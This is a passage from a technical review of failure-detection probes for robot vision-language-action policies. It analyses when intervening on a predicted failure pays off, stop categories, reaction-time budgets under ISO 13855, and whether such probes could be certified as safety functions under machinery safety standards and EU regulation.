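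The reason to use AEGIS is to save computation. Where there is enough computing power, running π0.5 all the time is the better choice. AEGIS used π0.5 for 38% of steps and achieved 32% as many rescues as π0.5 did when run throughout. Chen estimates from parameter counts that AEGIS takes 44% of the computation of running π0.5 throughout. But SmolVLA has to keep running to supply the probe, and counting it for the whole episode raises the estimate to about 49%.

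Another baseline, which returned to an earlier point in the episode and tried again, did better than AEGIS, rescuing 15.5% of failures. Chen says in the description of the method that the weak policy made the second attempt, but in the discussion of the results that a strong policy did. If it was the weak policy, a fresh start was more useful than a stronger policy taking over partway through. A real robot might not be able to do the same, because it can move its arm back but can't put spilled coffee back in the cup. The choice of stronger policy matters too, since GR00T also rescued 15.5% when it took over instead of π0.5.

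### When intervening helps

Chen included these controls because research on language models had found that acting on an accurate failure predictor can make an agent less successful. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict when a language-model agent would fail. When the predicted risk was high, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning to its instructions. The predictor had an AUROC of 0.94, but using it to undo actions lowered one agent's success rate on a set of multi-step questions from 64% to 38%.

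The predictor is a separate language model with 0.6 billion parameters that Vasudev and colleagues fine-tuned, although Chen calls it a probe. Its AUROC was 0.94 overall across three agents, but 0.897 for the agent that lost 26 points. The same intervention left another agent's success rate unchanged at 70.3%, so the damage depended heavily on how well the agent coped with interruptions.

The condition for a net benefit follows from counting rescued failures and broken successes. Suppose the policy alone fails a share p of N attempts. If the response rescues a share r of those failures, it adds p·r·N successes. If it breaks a share d of the attempts that would have succeeded, it removes (1 − p)·d·N. The change in the success rate is

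Δ = p·r − (1 − p)·d

This is positive when

p > d / (r + d)

AEGIS turned 65 of SmolVLA's 646 failures into successes (10.1%) and 10 of its 54 successes into failures (18.5%). The break-even failure rate, above which intervening raises overall success, is therefore about 65%. SmolVLA failed 92% of its episodes, so intervening helped. If the same rates applied to a policy that failed half the time, AEGIS would lower success by about 4 percentage points. The break-even rate was 87% for blind handover, 78% for random handover and 32% for running π0.5 throughout.

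The 65% break-even rate is imprecise because it rests on only 54 successes that interventions could have broken. Uncertainty in d alone means the rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 75%. A more capable policy might also tolerate interruptions better or worse than SmolVLA does. Still, AEGIS's result offers little reassurance for robots that already succeed most of the time.

If the 73 missing tasks are successes that the intervention broke, the same calculation gives ProbeAct a break-even rate of about 20%. The policy failed 34% of those tasks, so intervening was worthwhile. Pushing back after a grasp has visibly failed is less likely to disturb a good attempt than handing over control based on a prediction.

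Vasudev and colleagues recommend estimating r and d in a pilot of 50 tasks before switching on interventions. In their test on simulated household tasks, one agent failed 89% of the time, and the pilot gave a break-even rate of 82%. Intervening then raised the success rate by 2.8 percentage points in the full test. But at an 89% failure rate, a 50-task pilot contains only five or six successes, too few to estimate d well. For a robot that usually succeeds, the pilot would contain too few failures to estimate r.

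In the formula, the rescued share r is the detection rate times the share of detected failures that the response saves. The broken share d is the false-alarm rate times the share of falsely interrupted attempts that the response ruins. The monitor in the earlier example detects 60% of failures and raises false alarms in 15% of successes. Suppose the response saves 20% of the failures it acts on and ruins 5% of the successes it interrupts. In 10,000 attempts with a 10% failure rate, it rescues 120 and breaks about 68. With a 1% failure rate, it rescues 12 and breaks about 74.

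Vasudev and colleagues calculated that even a perfect predictor would have raised their agents' success by only 4 to 8 points, because the agents recovered poorly when interrupted. Developers who already have a fairly accurate probe may therefore gain more from improving the response to an alarm than from improving the probe.

This calculation treats failures and broken successes as equally important. If a failure means a burn and a broken success means a carrot left on the table, a response that lowers the success rate can still be right. The clearest case is a plain stop, which rescues no tasks and interrupts any attempt that triggers it, including those that would have succeeded. It can only lower the success rate, so it has to be justified by the harm it prevents.

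### Handing over to a person

*SAFE* proposes human takeover as one response to its alarms. A person can recognise that a child wants the knife, or that the pan is hot, when neither the policy nor the probe can. But as Chen points out, *SAFE* reports no recovery rate. The quality of its alarms therefore doesn't show how well people would finish the task after taking over.

After an alarm calls an operator, the arm also has to do something, usually hold still, while the operator looks at the scene and understands it. The handover is therefore only as safe as the position the arm holds. The operator also needs to know what triggered the alarm and what the gripper is holding. A predicted failure type could help, but a wrong prediction could direct the operator's attention to the wrong object.

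Frequent false alarms make a human operator less useful. In the example above, only 4% of the monitor's alarms are correct at a 1% failure rate, so an operator might soon dismiss them without looking carefully. Having a stronger policy or a second check handle routine alarms first would reduce the operator's workload, provided nobody is in danger in the meantime.

When a person returns control to the policy, the arm may be in a position that was rare in the policy's training data, and the probe may immediately raise another alarm. AEGIS's rule of waiting until the score has stayed low for a while would also be useful at this stage, with the person confirming the return.

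### Stopping and cutting the power

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. A category 0 stop cuts power to the machine's motors immediately. A category 1 stop uses the motors to bring the machine to a controlled halt, then cuts their power. A category 2 stop also brings the machine to a controlled halt but leaves the motors powered. An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1.

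Many industrial arms have brakes that close when the power goes off, so the joints lock instead of collapsing. What the gripper does depends on its design. Some grippers keep their hold without power, while others let go. A stop that is safe for an empty arm can therefore be dangerous in other situations:

| Stop | Hot pan above a person | Gripper closed on a hand | Standing humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
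| Category 0 | The jolt can spill the oil, and the gripper may drop the pan | Locked joints can trap the hand | It falls |
| Category 1 | The halt is smoother, but the gripper may drop the pan when power goes off | The hand may stay trapped | It falls unless it reaches a stable position first |
| Category 2 | The pan stays above the person | The motors may keep squeezing | It can stay upright if its balance controller keeps running |

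None of the three stops resolves the first two situations. The robot should move the pan slowly to a clear surface before it stops, but it should open the gripper at once if it has caught someone's hand. Each response would be the worst one in the other situation. The controller can't distinguish the two from a single failure score. It needs data on what the gripper is holding and whether a person is in contact with it, for instance from a force sensor.

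A more drastic response is not necessarily safer. Developers have to decide in advance which state is safe in each situation and how the robot will reach it. A Simplex-style fallback controller must be able to reach that state from wherever the policy has left the arm. If the fallback relies on the same cameras as the policy, an object that blocks the view can disable both.

For a humanoid, the safe state might be sitting or kneeling. Getting there takes time and working motors, so the alarm has to come while the robot still has its balance. Cutting the power is the last step, once the robot can no longer fall.

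## How quickly the whole chain can stop a robot

A robot can make the right kind of stop and still hit someone if it stops too late. Papers on probes usually report how long the probe takes to compute its score, but this is the smallest part of the delay. The delay also includes the time from the hazard appearing to the alarm, and from the alarm to the arm coming to rest.

### Computing the score

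Bhardwaj and colleagues timed monitors on an RTX A6000 graphics card. Podolinsky and colleagues used an RTX 4090, and also ran most monitors on four threads of an ordinary processor. These are the times per score in milliseconds:

| Monitor | RTX A6000 | RTX 4090 | Processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear progress probe | 0.026 | – | – |
| *SAFE*, MLP | 0.12 | 0.034 | 0.032 |
| *SAFE*, LSTM | 0.18 | 0.066 | 0.86 |
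| VLA-TuG | – | 0.12 | 0.94 |
| STAC | 0.40 | 21.3 | – |
| Distance to stored activations | – | 13.2 | 369 |
| Robometer (4 billion parameters) | 550 | – | – |

The same method can seem fast or slow depending on what the researchers time. Podolinsky and colleagues had STAC compare ten plans from the policy, and their 21.3 ms includes the time to produce those plans, which the 0.40 ms figure probably leaves out. *SAFE* reports that producing ten plans instead of one made π0 1.52 times slower and π0-FAST 2.21 times slower on an RTX 3090.

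A probe can't raise an alarm until the policy has processed the image. GR00T takes 54 ms to do this, while the VLA-TuG monitor itself takes 0.12 ms. Podolinsky and colleagues acknowledge that a faster monitor would help little, because it would still have to wait for the policy.

The difference between 0.026 and 0.18 ms therefore doesn't matter for safety, but Robometer's 550 ms does. If a hazard appears just after Robometer starts computing a score, it has to finish that score and compute another before it can detect the hazard, which takes about 1.1 seconds.

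### Waiting for the next image

In the LIBERO-X tests, GR00T produced eight actions per call and the arm executed 20 actions a second, so the policy processed a new image every 400 ms. If a hazard appears just after one image, the next image shows it 400 ms later. The policy call then takes another 54 ms, so the alarm comes 454 ms after the hazard appears, even if the probe recognises it in that image. A person walking at 1.6 metres a second covers 0.73 metres in that time, before the arm begins to brake.

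This calculation assumes that the arm keeps moving while the network computes. If the arm stops and waits for each new chunk, the cycle lasts 454 ms and the longest delay is 508 ms. *FASTER* (2026) models the reaction time as uniformly distributed, because a hazard can appear at any point in the cycle. If E is the time spent executing a chunk and I is the time for a policy call, with E at least as long as I, the delays are:

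| Execution | Shortest | Average | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop and wait | I | E/2 + 1.5 × I | E + 2 × I |
| Keep moving | I | E/2 + I | E + I |

For GR00T in LIBERO-X, the average delay is 281 ms if the arm stops and waits, and 254 ms if it keeps moving. Safety engineers plan for the longest delay because a person could reach into the workspace at any moment.

The delay varies widely between robots. On the real arm used by Podolinsky and colleagues, GR00T produced six actions per call at 50 actions a second. The longest delay was about 174 ms, during which a person walks 0.28 m. *Adaptive Action Chunking at Inference-time for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) notes that π0 plans 50 actions and executes 16 or 25. At 50 actions a second, 25 actions take 500 ms. *Same Path, Less Time* (2026) reports a call time of 150 ms for π0's successor, π0.5. Adding that would bring the longest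 delay to 650 ms, during which a person walks just over a metre.

### From the alarm to a standstill

The full chain also includes the camera, the connection to the computer and the brakes. In *Acting While Understanding* (2026), the model ran on a separate server, and communication with the robot typically took 10 to 15 ms, which the paper's figures for model speed exclude.

Camera and braking delays depend on the hardware, so the following budget uses assumed values for both. A camera that takes 30 images a second can supply an image that is 33 ms old. The budget allows 300 ms for the arm to stop, but the real figure depends on the arm's speed, its load and how far it is stretched out.

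| Stage | Longest time | Distance a person walks |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the next policy call | 400 ms | 0.64 m |
| Age of the camera image | 33 ms | 0.05 m |
| Communication | 15 ms | 0.02 m |
| Policy call | 54 ms | 0.09 m |
| Probe | 0.12 ms | 0.0002 m |
| Braking | 300 ms | 0.48 m |
| Total | 802 ms | 1.28 m |

A probe that took no time at all would save a fifth of a millimetre.

ISO 13855 is the international standard that engineers use to convert such delays into distances. It specifies how far a safeguard, such as a light curtain, must be from the danger it protects against. The current edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), replaced the 2010 edition in November 2024. According to Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a manufacturer of safety equipment, the formula is now

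S = (K × T) + D_DS + Z

S is the required distance in millimetres and T is the time from detection to a safe state. K is the speed of approach, which is 2,000 mm/s for a reaching hand and 1,600 mm/s for a walking person. If the faster speed gives a distance above 500 mm, designers may use the slower one, provided the result is still at least 500 mm. D_DS allows for how far someone can reach past the safeguard before it reacts, and Z allows for factors such as measurement error and weakening brakes.

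With T = 0.802 seconds, the faster speed of 2,000 mm/s gives 1,604 mm, so the designer may use 1,600 mm/s instead. The distance is then 1,283 mm plus the two supplements.

This assumes that the danger stays in one place, but a robot arm can move towards the person. The 2024 edition adds a term for this:

S_M = v₀T − (d/2)t_m² + (a/2)t_c²

Here v₀ is the arm's initial speed, d its deceleration, t_m the braking time, a its possible acceleration and t_c the control system's response time. Suppose the arm moves at 500 mm/s and brakes evenly over 0.3 seconds, so d is 1,667 mm/s². Without acceleration, S_M is 401 − 75 = 326 mm. The total is about 1.61 m before supplements, which is further than many table-top arms can reach. The acceleration term would increase the total further if the rest of the action chunk contained faster movements.

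The formula is only a rough guide here, because the standard was written for devices such as light curtains, laser scanners and pressure-sensitive mats. The standard also doesn't cover running, jumping or falling, and it applies only to people aged 14 and over, so using the formula would not ensure that a household robot keeps a safe distance from a running child.

A chain this slow also can't protect someone who is already working beside the arm, because a hand 20 cm from the gripper can reach it in a tenth of a second. For close work, the robot has to be unable to cause serious injury on contact. IBF Solutions, a company that advises on machine safety, calls this approach power and force limiting and distinguishes between contact that pushes a person away and contact that clamps a hand. A late stop matters most when a hand is clamped, because the person can't move out of the way.

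### Shortening the chain

The simplest way to shorten the delay is to execute fewer actions before the next policy call. With four actions instead of eight, GR00T's longest delay to an alarm falls from 454 to 254 ms, and the distance walked in that time falls from 0.73 to 0.41 m. The number of actions can't always be cut to one, because the policy call itself takes time. At 20 actions a second, each action lasts 50 ms, so a network that needs 54 ms per call can't finish a new call for every action.

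Shorter chunks can also make the robot jerkier and slower. If the arm stops for each of π0.5's 150 ms calls, it stands still 27% of the time with eight actions per chunk and 43% with four. *When to Switch* (2026) aims to make longer chunks reliable so that the robot pauses less. Longer chunks may improve ordinary work, but they give an activation probe fewer chances to detect a hazard. With 16 actions per chunk, the longest delay would be 854 ms.

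Other methods execute only the part of a chunk that seems reliable. They don't solve this problem, because a plan that seemed reliable can become unsafe if someone puts a hand in the way.

#### Cancelling a chunk

An alarm should immediately cancel any actions left in the current chunk. AEGIS instead finishes the chunk before it hands over control, which could delay the handover by up to half a second if a chunk has ten actions and the robot executes 20 a second. That delay may be acceptable for rescuing a task, but not for stopping an arm that is moving towards someone.

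The system has to detect a change before it can cancel a chunk, but a probe can't do this between policy calls. *React When You Need To* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a separate estimator that continuously compares the scene with the image used for the last policy call. A large change triggers a new call early, and the arm moves smoothly to the new chunk.

With a camera that takes 30 images a second and a 54 ms call, such a trigger could cut the longest delay before an alarm to about 87 ms, plus the time the estimator takes. The arm could also slow down as soon as the scene changes, while the policy is still computing. Wu and colleagues report an average success rate of 95% on real tasks, 55 percentage points above the best alternative. This shows that the robot adapts well to changes, but task success doesn't measure how far the arm travels before it stops.

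#### Computing while the arm moves

With asynchronous inference, the policy computes the next chunk while the arm executes the current one. *FASTER* points out that this reduces the average reaction time by only half a policy call compared with stopping and waiting. That is 27 ms for GR00T and 75 ms for π0.5.

Asynchronous inference also has a safety disadvantage, because the arm keeps following a plan made before the hazard appeared, whereas an arm that waits for the policy stands still while it waits. *VLASH* (2025) notes that the new chunk is also out of date by the time it starts, because the robot and the scene have changed during the computation.

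Some methods for smoothly joining the old and new chunks make the policy call longer. One of them, RTC, fits the new plan to actions the arm will already have carried out. In *Same Path, Less Time*, this made π0.5's call 1.79 times longer, or about 269 ms. *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a version that does this work during training and adds no computation while the robot runs.

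How early a probe can raise an alarm depends on where it sits in the network. According to *Same Path, Less Time*, π0.5's vision-language part takes about 55% of the call, or 82 ms. A probe on this part could raise an alarm roughly 68 ms before the action chunk is ready. RTC should not delay this alarm, because its extra computation comes later, when the policy refines the actions. A probe on the action expert has to wait for at least some of that refinement.

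Cutting the refining steps from ten to one would shorten SmolVLA's call from 206 to about 49 ms, but π0.5's only from 150 to 90 ms. A faster action expert can't bring π0.5's call below the time the vision-language part takes.

#### A fast network under a slow one

*Acting While Understanding* divides the policy into a slow module that interprets the scene and a fast one that computes a new action chunk at every control step. A probe on the fast module could therefore score every action.

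The fast module works from the slow module's latest finished interpretation of the scene, the robot's own state and its recent actions. If a hand enters the camera's view, the fast module has no information about it until the slow module finishes its next update. A probe on the fast module would therefore produce scores more often than one on the slow module, but it wouldn't detect the hand any sooner. The system also blends each new plan with earlier ones, so a sudden change of direction takes effect gradually.

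This design can shorten the reaction to a person only if the fast module has a direct input that detects the person, such as a small camera network or a force sensor. The module must also be able to stop its motion immediately, without blending.

#### A separate proximity sensor

A proximity sensor doesn't have to wait for the policy. If the sensor and its controller take 100 ms and the arm takes 300 ms to stop, the whole chain takes 400 ms. A person walks 0.64 m in that time, half the distance in the earlier budget. The current edition of ISO 13855 also covers speed and separation control, in which the robot changes its speed or path based on where it detects parts of the body.

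But the sensor can't detect that the robot is about to put a gasoline can on a hot stove. An activation probe may have several seconds to detect this, so a half-second delay matters much less. The sensible design uses the sensor for people approaching the arm and the probe for mistakes that take longer to develop.

### Delays in recognising a failure

The timing budget applies only if the probe detects the hazard in the first image that shows it, and failure probes are often much slower. In simulations by Bhardwaj and colleagues, the average alarm came 53% of the way through the episode for *SAFE*'s LSTM and 60% for the progress probe. In a 20-second episode, those alarms would come after 10.6 and 12 seconds.

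If a robot gets stuck on a drawer at second 8 and the alarm comes at second 12, it has wasted four seconds. An arm moving at half a metre a second travels two metres in those four seconds, so any collision would have happened long before the alarm. A progress probe is especially unsuited to detecting collisions, because an arm can hit someone while its task is on schedule.

The average detection time also depends on how researchers treat failures that never trigger an alarm. *SAFE* counts them as detected at the end of the episode, while Bhardwaj and colleagues average over detected failures only. If a monitor detects 60% of failures, on average 40% of the way through the episode, the first method gives an average of 64% and the second gives 40%.

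Alarm delay is more informative when measured from the onset of failure. Podolinsky and colleagues repeated their early-detection test with every onset moved two seconds later, so that alarms up to two seconds late also counted. With π0.5 on unseen LIBERO-10 tasks, VLA-TuG's score rose from 47.9 to 55.4, while STAC's rose from 36.4 to 53.2. STAC evidently raises many of its alarms in the two seconds after onset. This may be soon enough to stop a robot from continuing a failed task, but it may be too late to protect someone walking towards the robot, who can cover 3.2 m in that time.

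An alarm before the onset may still come too late. The early detection rate counts an alarm as a full success even if it comes at the moment the cup leaves the gripper. If the arm needs 300 ms to stop, the alarm has to come at least 300 ms earlier to prevent the drop. VLA-TuG scores the situation only every 400 ms in LIBERO-X, so it will often have to detect the problem one policy call sooner. A better test for a monitor that triggers stops would count only alarms that precede the onset by at least the stopping time.

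Waiting for two high scores in a row would raise the longest delay in the LIBERO-X example from 454 to 854 ms, and a person would cover 1.37 m before the arm starts braking. Developers could require two high scores only for alarms about task failure and let a single high score slow the arm.

### Planning for the slowest call

VLA-TuG's 0.12 ms is the median of up to 2,000 measurements taken after warm-up, so about half were longer. Podolinsky and colleagues give no maximum for either the probe or the policy. ISO 13855 defines response time as a maximum, and according to Pilz, engineers measuring a new machine's overall response time use the highest of ten measurements.

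Ten measurements may be enough for a brake, but they are far too few for a neural network on a shared graphics card. Suppose one policy call in 1,000 takes 300 ms instead of 54 ms. At one call every 400 ms, the robot makes 9,000 calls an hour, and nine of them are slow. Ten measurements would have only a 1% chance of including one. The longest delay to an alarm, which is the 400 ms between calls plus the time for one call, would be 700 ms instead of 454 ms.

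Calls can be slow when several programs compete for the same processor. The robot may be running camera software, a second policy or a video model on the processor that computes the probe. Even a small probe is delayed if its input is waiting behind a much larger job. Moving the probe to another processor doesn't help much, because it still has to wait for the policy's activations.

Safety checks can also cause such delays. *Adaptive Safety Probing for Resource-Efficient Vision-Language-Action Models* runs slow checks only after a warning, which lowers the average computing time but means the longest computations happen when the robot may be in danger. Developers have to include the checks' full duration in the timing budget if the arm keeps moving until they finish, but the extra time does less harm if the arm slows down or holds still at the first warning.

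A separate timer can guard against slow probe calls by stopping the arm when the newest image the probe has scored is older than a set limit. In the LIBERO-X example, that image is normally 454 ms old just before the next score arrives, so the limit could be 500 ms. If a hazard appears just after an image is taken, then within half a second either the probe returns a new score or the timer stops the arm. The timer should run on its own hardware so that it still works if the computer running the probe freezes.

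The timer guarantees only that the score is recent, and the probe may still fail to recognise the hazard. With nine slow calls an hour, the timer would also stop the robot nine times an hour even if nothing was wrong. Raising the limit to 750 ms would avoid these stops, but a person could then walk 1.2 m before the arm began to brake. Reserving a graphics card for the policy and the probe could reduce the number of slow calls without raising the limit.

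## Whether a probe can serve as a certified safety function

A robot maker can use a probe to reduce dropped cups without proving how reliable the probe is. If the maker relies on it to keep people from harm, the probe becomes a safety function. The European Union's Machinery Regulation (*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*) defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure and whose failure could increase the risk. An example is the circuit that stops a robot arm when someone opens the gate of its cell.

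### Performance levels and integrity levels

ISO 13849-1 covers the safety-related parts of machine controls and grades them in performance levels (PL) from a to e. IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in all industries and grades them in safety integrity levels (SIL) from 1 to 4. For functions in frequent or continuous use, both standards limit the average rate of dangerous failures, meaning those that leave the function unable to protect anyone:

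| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Corresponding integrity level |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | none |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | SIL 1 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | SIL 1 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | SIL 2 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | SIL 3 |

Designers choose the level by asking how badly the machine could injure someone, how often people are exposed to it, and whether they could get out of the way. A safety function needs level d if a robot arm could permanently injure someone who works beside it all day but could usually step back in time. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218-1, the standard for industrial robots, made level d the default and required the function to keep working after any single fault.

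A rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour means one dangerous failure in 114 years of continuous operation. Engineers calculate such rates from data on components. If a single circuit fails dangerously once in 100 years on average, its rate is 1 / (100 × 8,760), or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is slightly too high for level d. Safety circuits for robots therefore usually have two channels that check each other.

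### Why a miss rate is a different quantity

These hourly rates describe random hardware faults, such as a relay whose contacts weld together. A probe can miss a hazard while every component works, and it will miss that hazard again whenever the same activations occur. A probe that misses 40% of failures would still miss 40% on a computer that meets SIL 3. Safety engineers call these repeatable misses systematic faults, and the standards control them mainly through rules on how developers specify, write and test a system.

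The units also differ. A miss rate counts misses per dangerous event, so converting it to an hourly rate requires knowing how often such events happen. If a robot makes one dangerous movement every 100 hours and the probe misses 1% of them, one goes undetected every 10,000 hours on average, a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour. If the robot makes one every 10,000 hours, the same probe gives a rate of 10⁻⁶, which matches the limit for level d. But most of that improvement comes from the policy making fewer dangerous movements, and a new task could make such movements more frequent.

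For functions needed no more than once a year, IEC 61508 uses a measure closer to a probe's miss rate, the average probability of failure on demand. SIL 1 requires it to be below 10%. In simulation, the progress probe of Bhardwaj and colleagues missed 36% of failures at a 5% false-alarm rate. But engineers calculate this probability from hardware faults, so even a probe with a 9% miss rate wouldn't qualify for SIL 1 on its miss rate alone.

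The maker of a light curtain can state the smallest object the curtain detects, then check this by passing a rod of that diameter through the beams. Nobody has an equivalent test object for all the ways a policy can go wrong, so the case for certifying a probe has to rest largely on statistics.

### The statistical burden

Suppose a probe misses a share p of failures. The chance that it catches all of n independent failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that p is below 1%, developers need

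0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05

which requires n = 299. If the probe misses one failure, they need 473 in total, and if it misses two, they need 628. A claim that the miss rate is below 0.1% requires 2,995 failures without a miss.

Even a probe that meets the target can easily fail this test. With a true miss rate of 0.5%, it would catch all 299 failures only 22% of the time.

The real-robot studies are too small to show that a probe misses few enough failures for certification. Podolinsky and colleagues collected 254 failures on their arm. If a probe caught all of them, and none had been used to train it, the result would support a claim that it misses no more than about 1.2% of failures. The 60 real failures recorded by Bhardwaj and colleagues could support a limit of about 5% at best.

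Failures also become harder to collect as the robot improves. If each attempt takes 30 seconds, one robot working without a break would need this long to produce 299 failures:

| Share of attempts that fail | Attempts needed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,990 | 25 hours |
| 1% | 29,900 | 10 days |
| 0.01% | 2,990,000 | 2.8 years |

The last row is the most relevant to safety, because dangerous failures should be much rarer than dropped carrots. Developers could stage or simulate hazards, but the claim would then cover only those hazards.

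The formula assumes independent failures, which a test on a few tasks doesn't provide. Suppose the 300 failures come from six tasks, 50 from each, and the probe tends to catch or miss failures of the same task together, with a correlation of 0.1. By a standard correction for grouped data, they count as about 300 / (1 + 49 × 0.1), or 51, independent failures. Catching all 300 would then support only a claim that the probe misses less than about 6% of failures. Conformal calibration doesn't reduce the number of failures needed, because it bounds false alarms, not misses.

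### Faults that affect both the policy and the probe

The main engineering objection to certifying a probe as a safety function is that it isn't independent of the policy it monitors, because both use the same camera, vision encoder and processor. A smear on the lens can hide a hand from both. If the encoder produces nearly the same features for a drinking glass as for the table behind it, the policy may knock the glass over, and the probe will have no signal that the glass is there. If the graphics card freezes, the arm may continue with its last action chunk while the probe produces no new scores.

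The Machinery Regulation requires protective devices to stop the moving parts, or prevent them from starting, if a component of the device is missing or fails. A probe with a stuck input, like the one behind the faulty hook in *AEGIS*, could violate this rule by letting the robot keep moving. The timer and the check for varying activations described earlier would catch a frozen processor or a stuck input, but not the smear or the missing features of the glass.

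Combining a probe with another monitor helps less if both can fail for the same reason. Suppose a robot's probe and its separate person detector use the same camera, and each misses 1,000 of 10,000 dangerous events. If their misses are independent, both will miss about 100 of the same events, or 1% (10% × 10%).

Now suppose that a camera fault blinds both in 500 of the 10,000 events, and that their other misses are independent. Each monitor misses another 500 of the remaining 9,500, and by chance they both miss about 26 of these. The total is 526, more than five times as many as before, although neither monitor has become less accurate. If m is the miss rate of each monitor and c is the share of events in which a common fault blinds both, the share that both miss is

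c + (m − c)² / (1 − c)

| Events in which a common fault blinds both | Events that both miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 100 | 182 |
| 500 | 526 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 |

With 500 common faults, even a probe that was perfect whenever the camera worked would leave 500 events undetected. A second camera or a check for a dirty lens would help more than a better probe. Replacing the person detector with a laser scanner would remove the camera as a common cause, but the scanner and the probe might still share a power supply.

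Developers therefore can't multiply two miss rates from separate tests and claim the result as the combined miss rate. They have to test both monitors on the same events, including events with glare, dirt and blocked views. ISO 13849-1 has a similar rule for hardware with two channels. Designers score their precautions against faults that could affect both channels, and need at least 65 points out of 100. These precautions include separate wiring and different technologies.

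### Updating the policy

Retraining a policy can invalidate its probe even if the robot behaves exactly as before. For example, if a layer has two neurons and the probe reads only the first, retraining could swap the neurons' roles along with the weights that connect them to the next layer. The policy's output would stay the same, but the probe would read the wrong neuron. Real retraining changes activations less neatly. A light update may leave the probe nearly as accurate as before, but developers can't tell whether it has by watching the robot.

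As a quick first check, developers can run recorded images through the new network and see whether the probe still separates the old failures from the old successes. This won't show how the new policy fails. It may now grip cups too hard instead of dropping them, and the recordings would then contain no examples of its main problem. Developers would then need to refit the probe, recalibrate its threshold and collect another 299 failures to renew the 1% claim. At a failure rate of 1%, collecting them would take one robot about ten days per update, which is manageable for a company with a fleet but not for a small laboratory.

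Developers could avoid some of this work by attaching the probe to a part of the network that the update leaves frozen. For example, if they retrain only the action expert, a probe on the vision-language backbone gets the same activations from the same images as before. Its threshold may still be wrong, because the new policy will bring the robot into different situations.

### Using a probe only to add stops

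A probe can still be useful without being a certified safety function. It may detect mistakes that laser scanners and force limits can't, such as a robot picking up bleach instead of water.

Designers can let the probe request a stop but never cancel or delay one from another device. If the probe fails, the scanner, the force limits and the emergency stop still work. The maker can leave the probe out of the risk assessment, so that its failure doesn't raise the risk above the level the assessment accepted. There is then a good argument that the probe isn't a safety function under the regulation's definition.

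This argument fails if the maker uses the probe as a reason to run the arm faster or leave out the scanner, or if operators trust the probe and pay less attention. It also assumes that an extra stop does no harm, which isn't true of an arm holding a hot pan over someone or a humanoid in mid-step. The argument is strongest for a fixed arm that already has conventional protection and weakest for a walking robot in a home.

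The benefit of the extra layer depends on how many dangerous events it catches that the other layers miss. Failure probes may catch few of these, since most unsafe episodes in Bolla's simulations ended in task success.

### Standards for robots and for AI

The current edition of ISO 10218-1 (ISO, 2025) covers industrial robots and treats the robot as an incomplete machine, because the risks also depend on its tool, task and surroundings. It doesn't apply where the public has access, so complying with it wouldn't show that a robot is safe in a kitchen.

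According to an ISO proposal for a new standard, existing standards left a gap for industrial robots that must balance. The standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of robots moving around, and ISO 13482, which covers service robots, excludes industrial settings. The new standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to fill the gap for workplaces closed to the public. According to ISO, it was still a committee draft under consultation in June 2026. The draft excludes household robots and dangerous loads such as acids and molten metal.

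An ISO panel studying the stability of humanoids expects to publish a standard by mid-2028, according to a *Wall Street Journal* article carried by Mint. In the same article, the founder of Neura Robotics says that when the company's 80 kg humanoid detects a fault, such as an unresponsive knee, it tries to regain its balance. If it can't, it collapses onto itself to avoid toppling onto someone. If a probe triggered this response, a false alarm could cause a fall.

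The main published document on AI in safety systems is ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). It distinguishes using AI inside a safety function, using conventional safety functions to protect people from equipment that AI controls, and using AI to design safety functions. A probe that triggers safety stops is AI inside a safety function. It is much easier to certify a conventional safety function, such as a laser scanner that stops a VLA-driven arm, because the scanner's reliability doesn't depend on the network.

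The technical report describes risks and methods but sets no requirements. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to set them. According to BSI, the British standards body, it covers the same three uses of AI and gives specific details on machine learning. The comment period on the committee draft of Part 3, which contains examples, closed in April 2026. Until the requirements are final, a maker who wants to certify a probe has to agree with the assessor on what evidence is sufficient.

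### The EU Machinery Regulation

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. It excludes machines designed for research and temporary use in laboratories, and this exclusion probably covers most of the robot arms in probe experiments. A company that sells a robot for use in Europe will generally have to comply.

The EU Machinery Regulation's strictest procedure applies to the products listed in its Annex I, Part A. These include safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" and machines with such systems built in. According to the draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), products in Part A always need an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation with official authority to check them.

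The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term covers a frozen probe, which learns from data but stops changing before sale. Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, argues that it does, because the risk comes from a system having learned its behaviour, whether or not it keeps learning after sale. Its example, a fixed neural network that detects anomalies in a factory, is close to a probe. Intertek sells assessments, so it would benefit from a broad reading.

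The regulation's wording better supports a narrower reading. It refers to a machine's "learning phase" and requires the maker to consider hazards that could arise from an "intended evolution" of its behaviour. It also lists "software ensuring safety functions" separately from self-evolving components, and a frozen probe would fit that entry. But a maker can't safely rely on this reading yet. In November 2026, IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reported that the editors of the Commission's official guide had not fully agreed on their draft about AI-supported safety functions. The Commission's guide won't be legally binding in any case.

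Even under a narrow reading, the maker might still need an outside assessment. Part B of the list includes logic units that ensure safety functions and devices that detect people. Makers can assess these products themselves only if they fully apply harmonised standards (European standards with official recognition) that cover all the relevant requirements. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) notes that no harmonised standards for AI are available under the regulation yet. A frozen probe that detects people might therefore also need assessment by a notified body.

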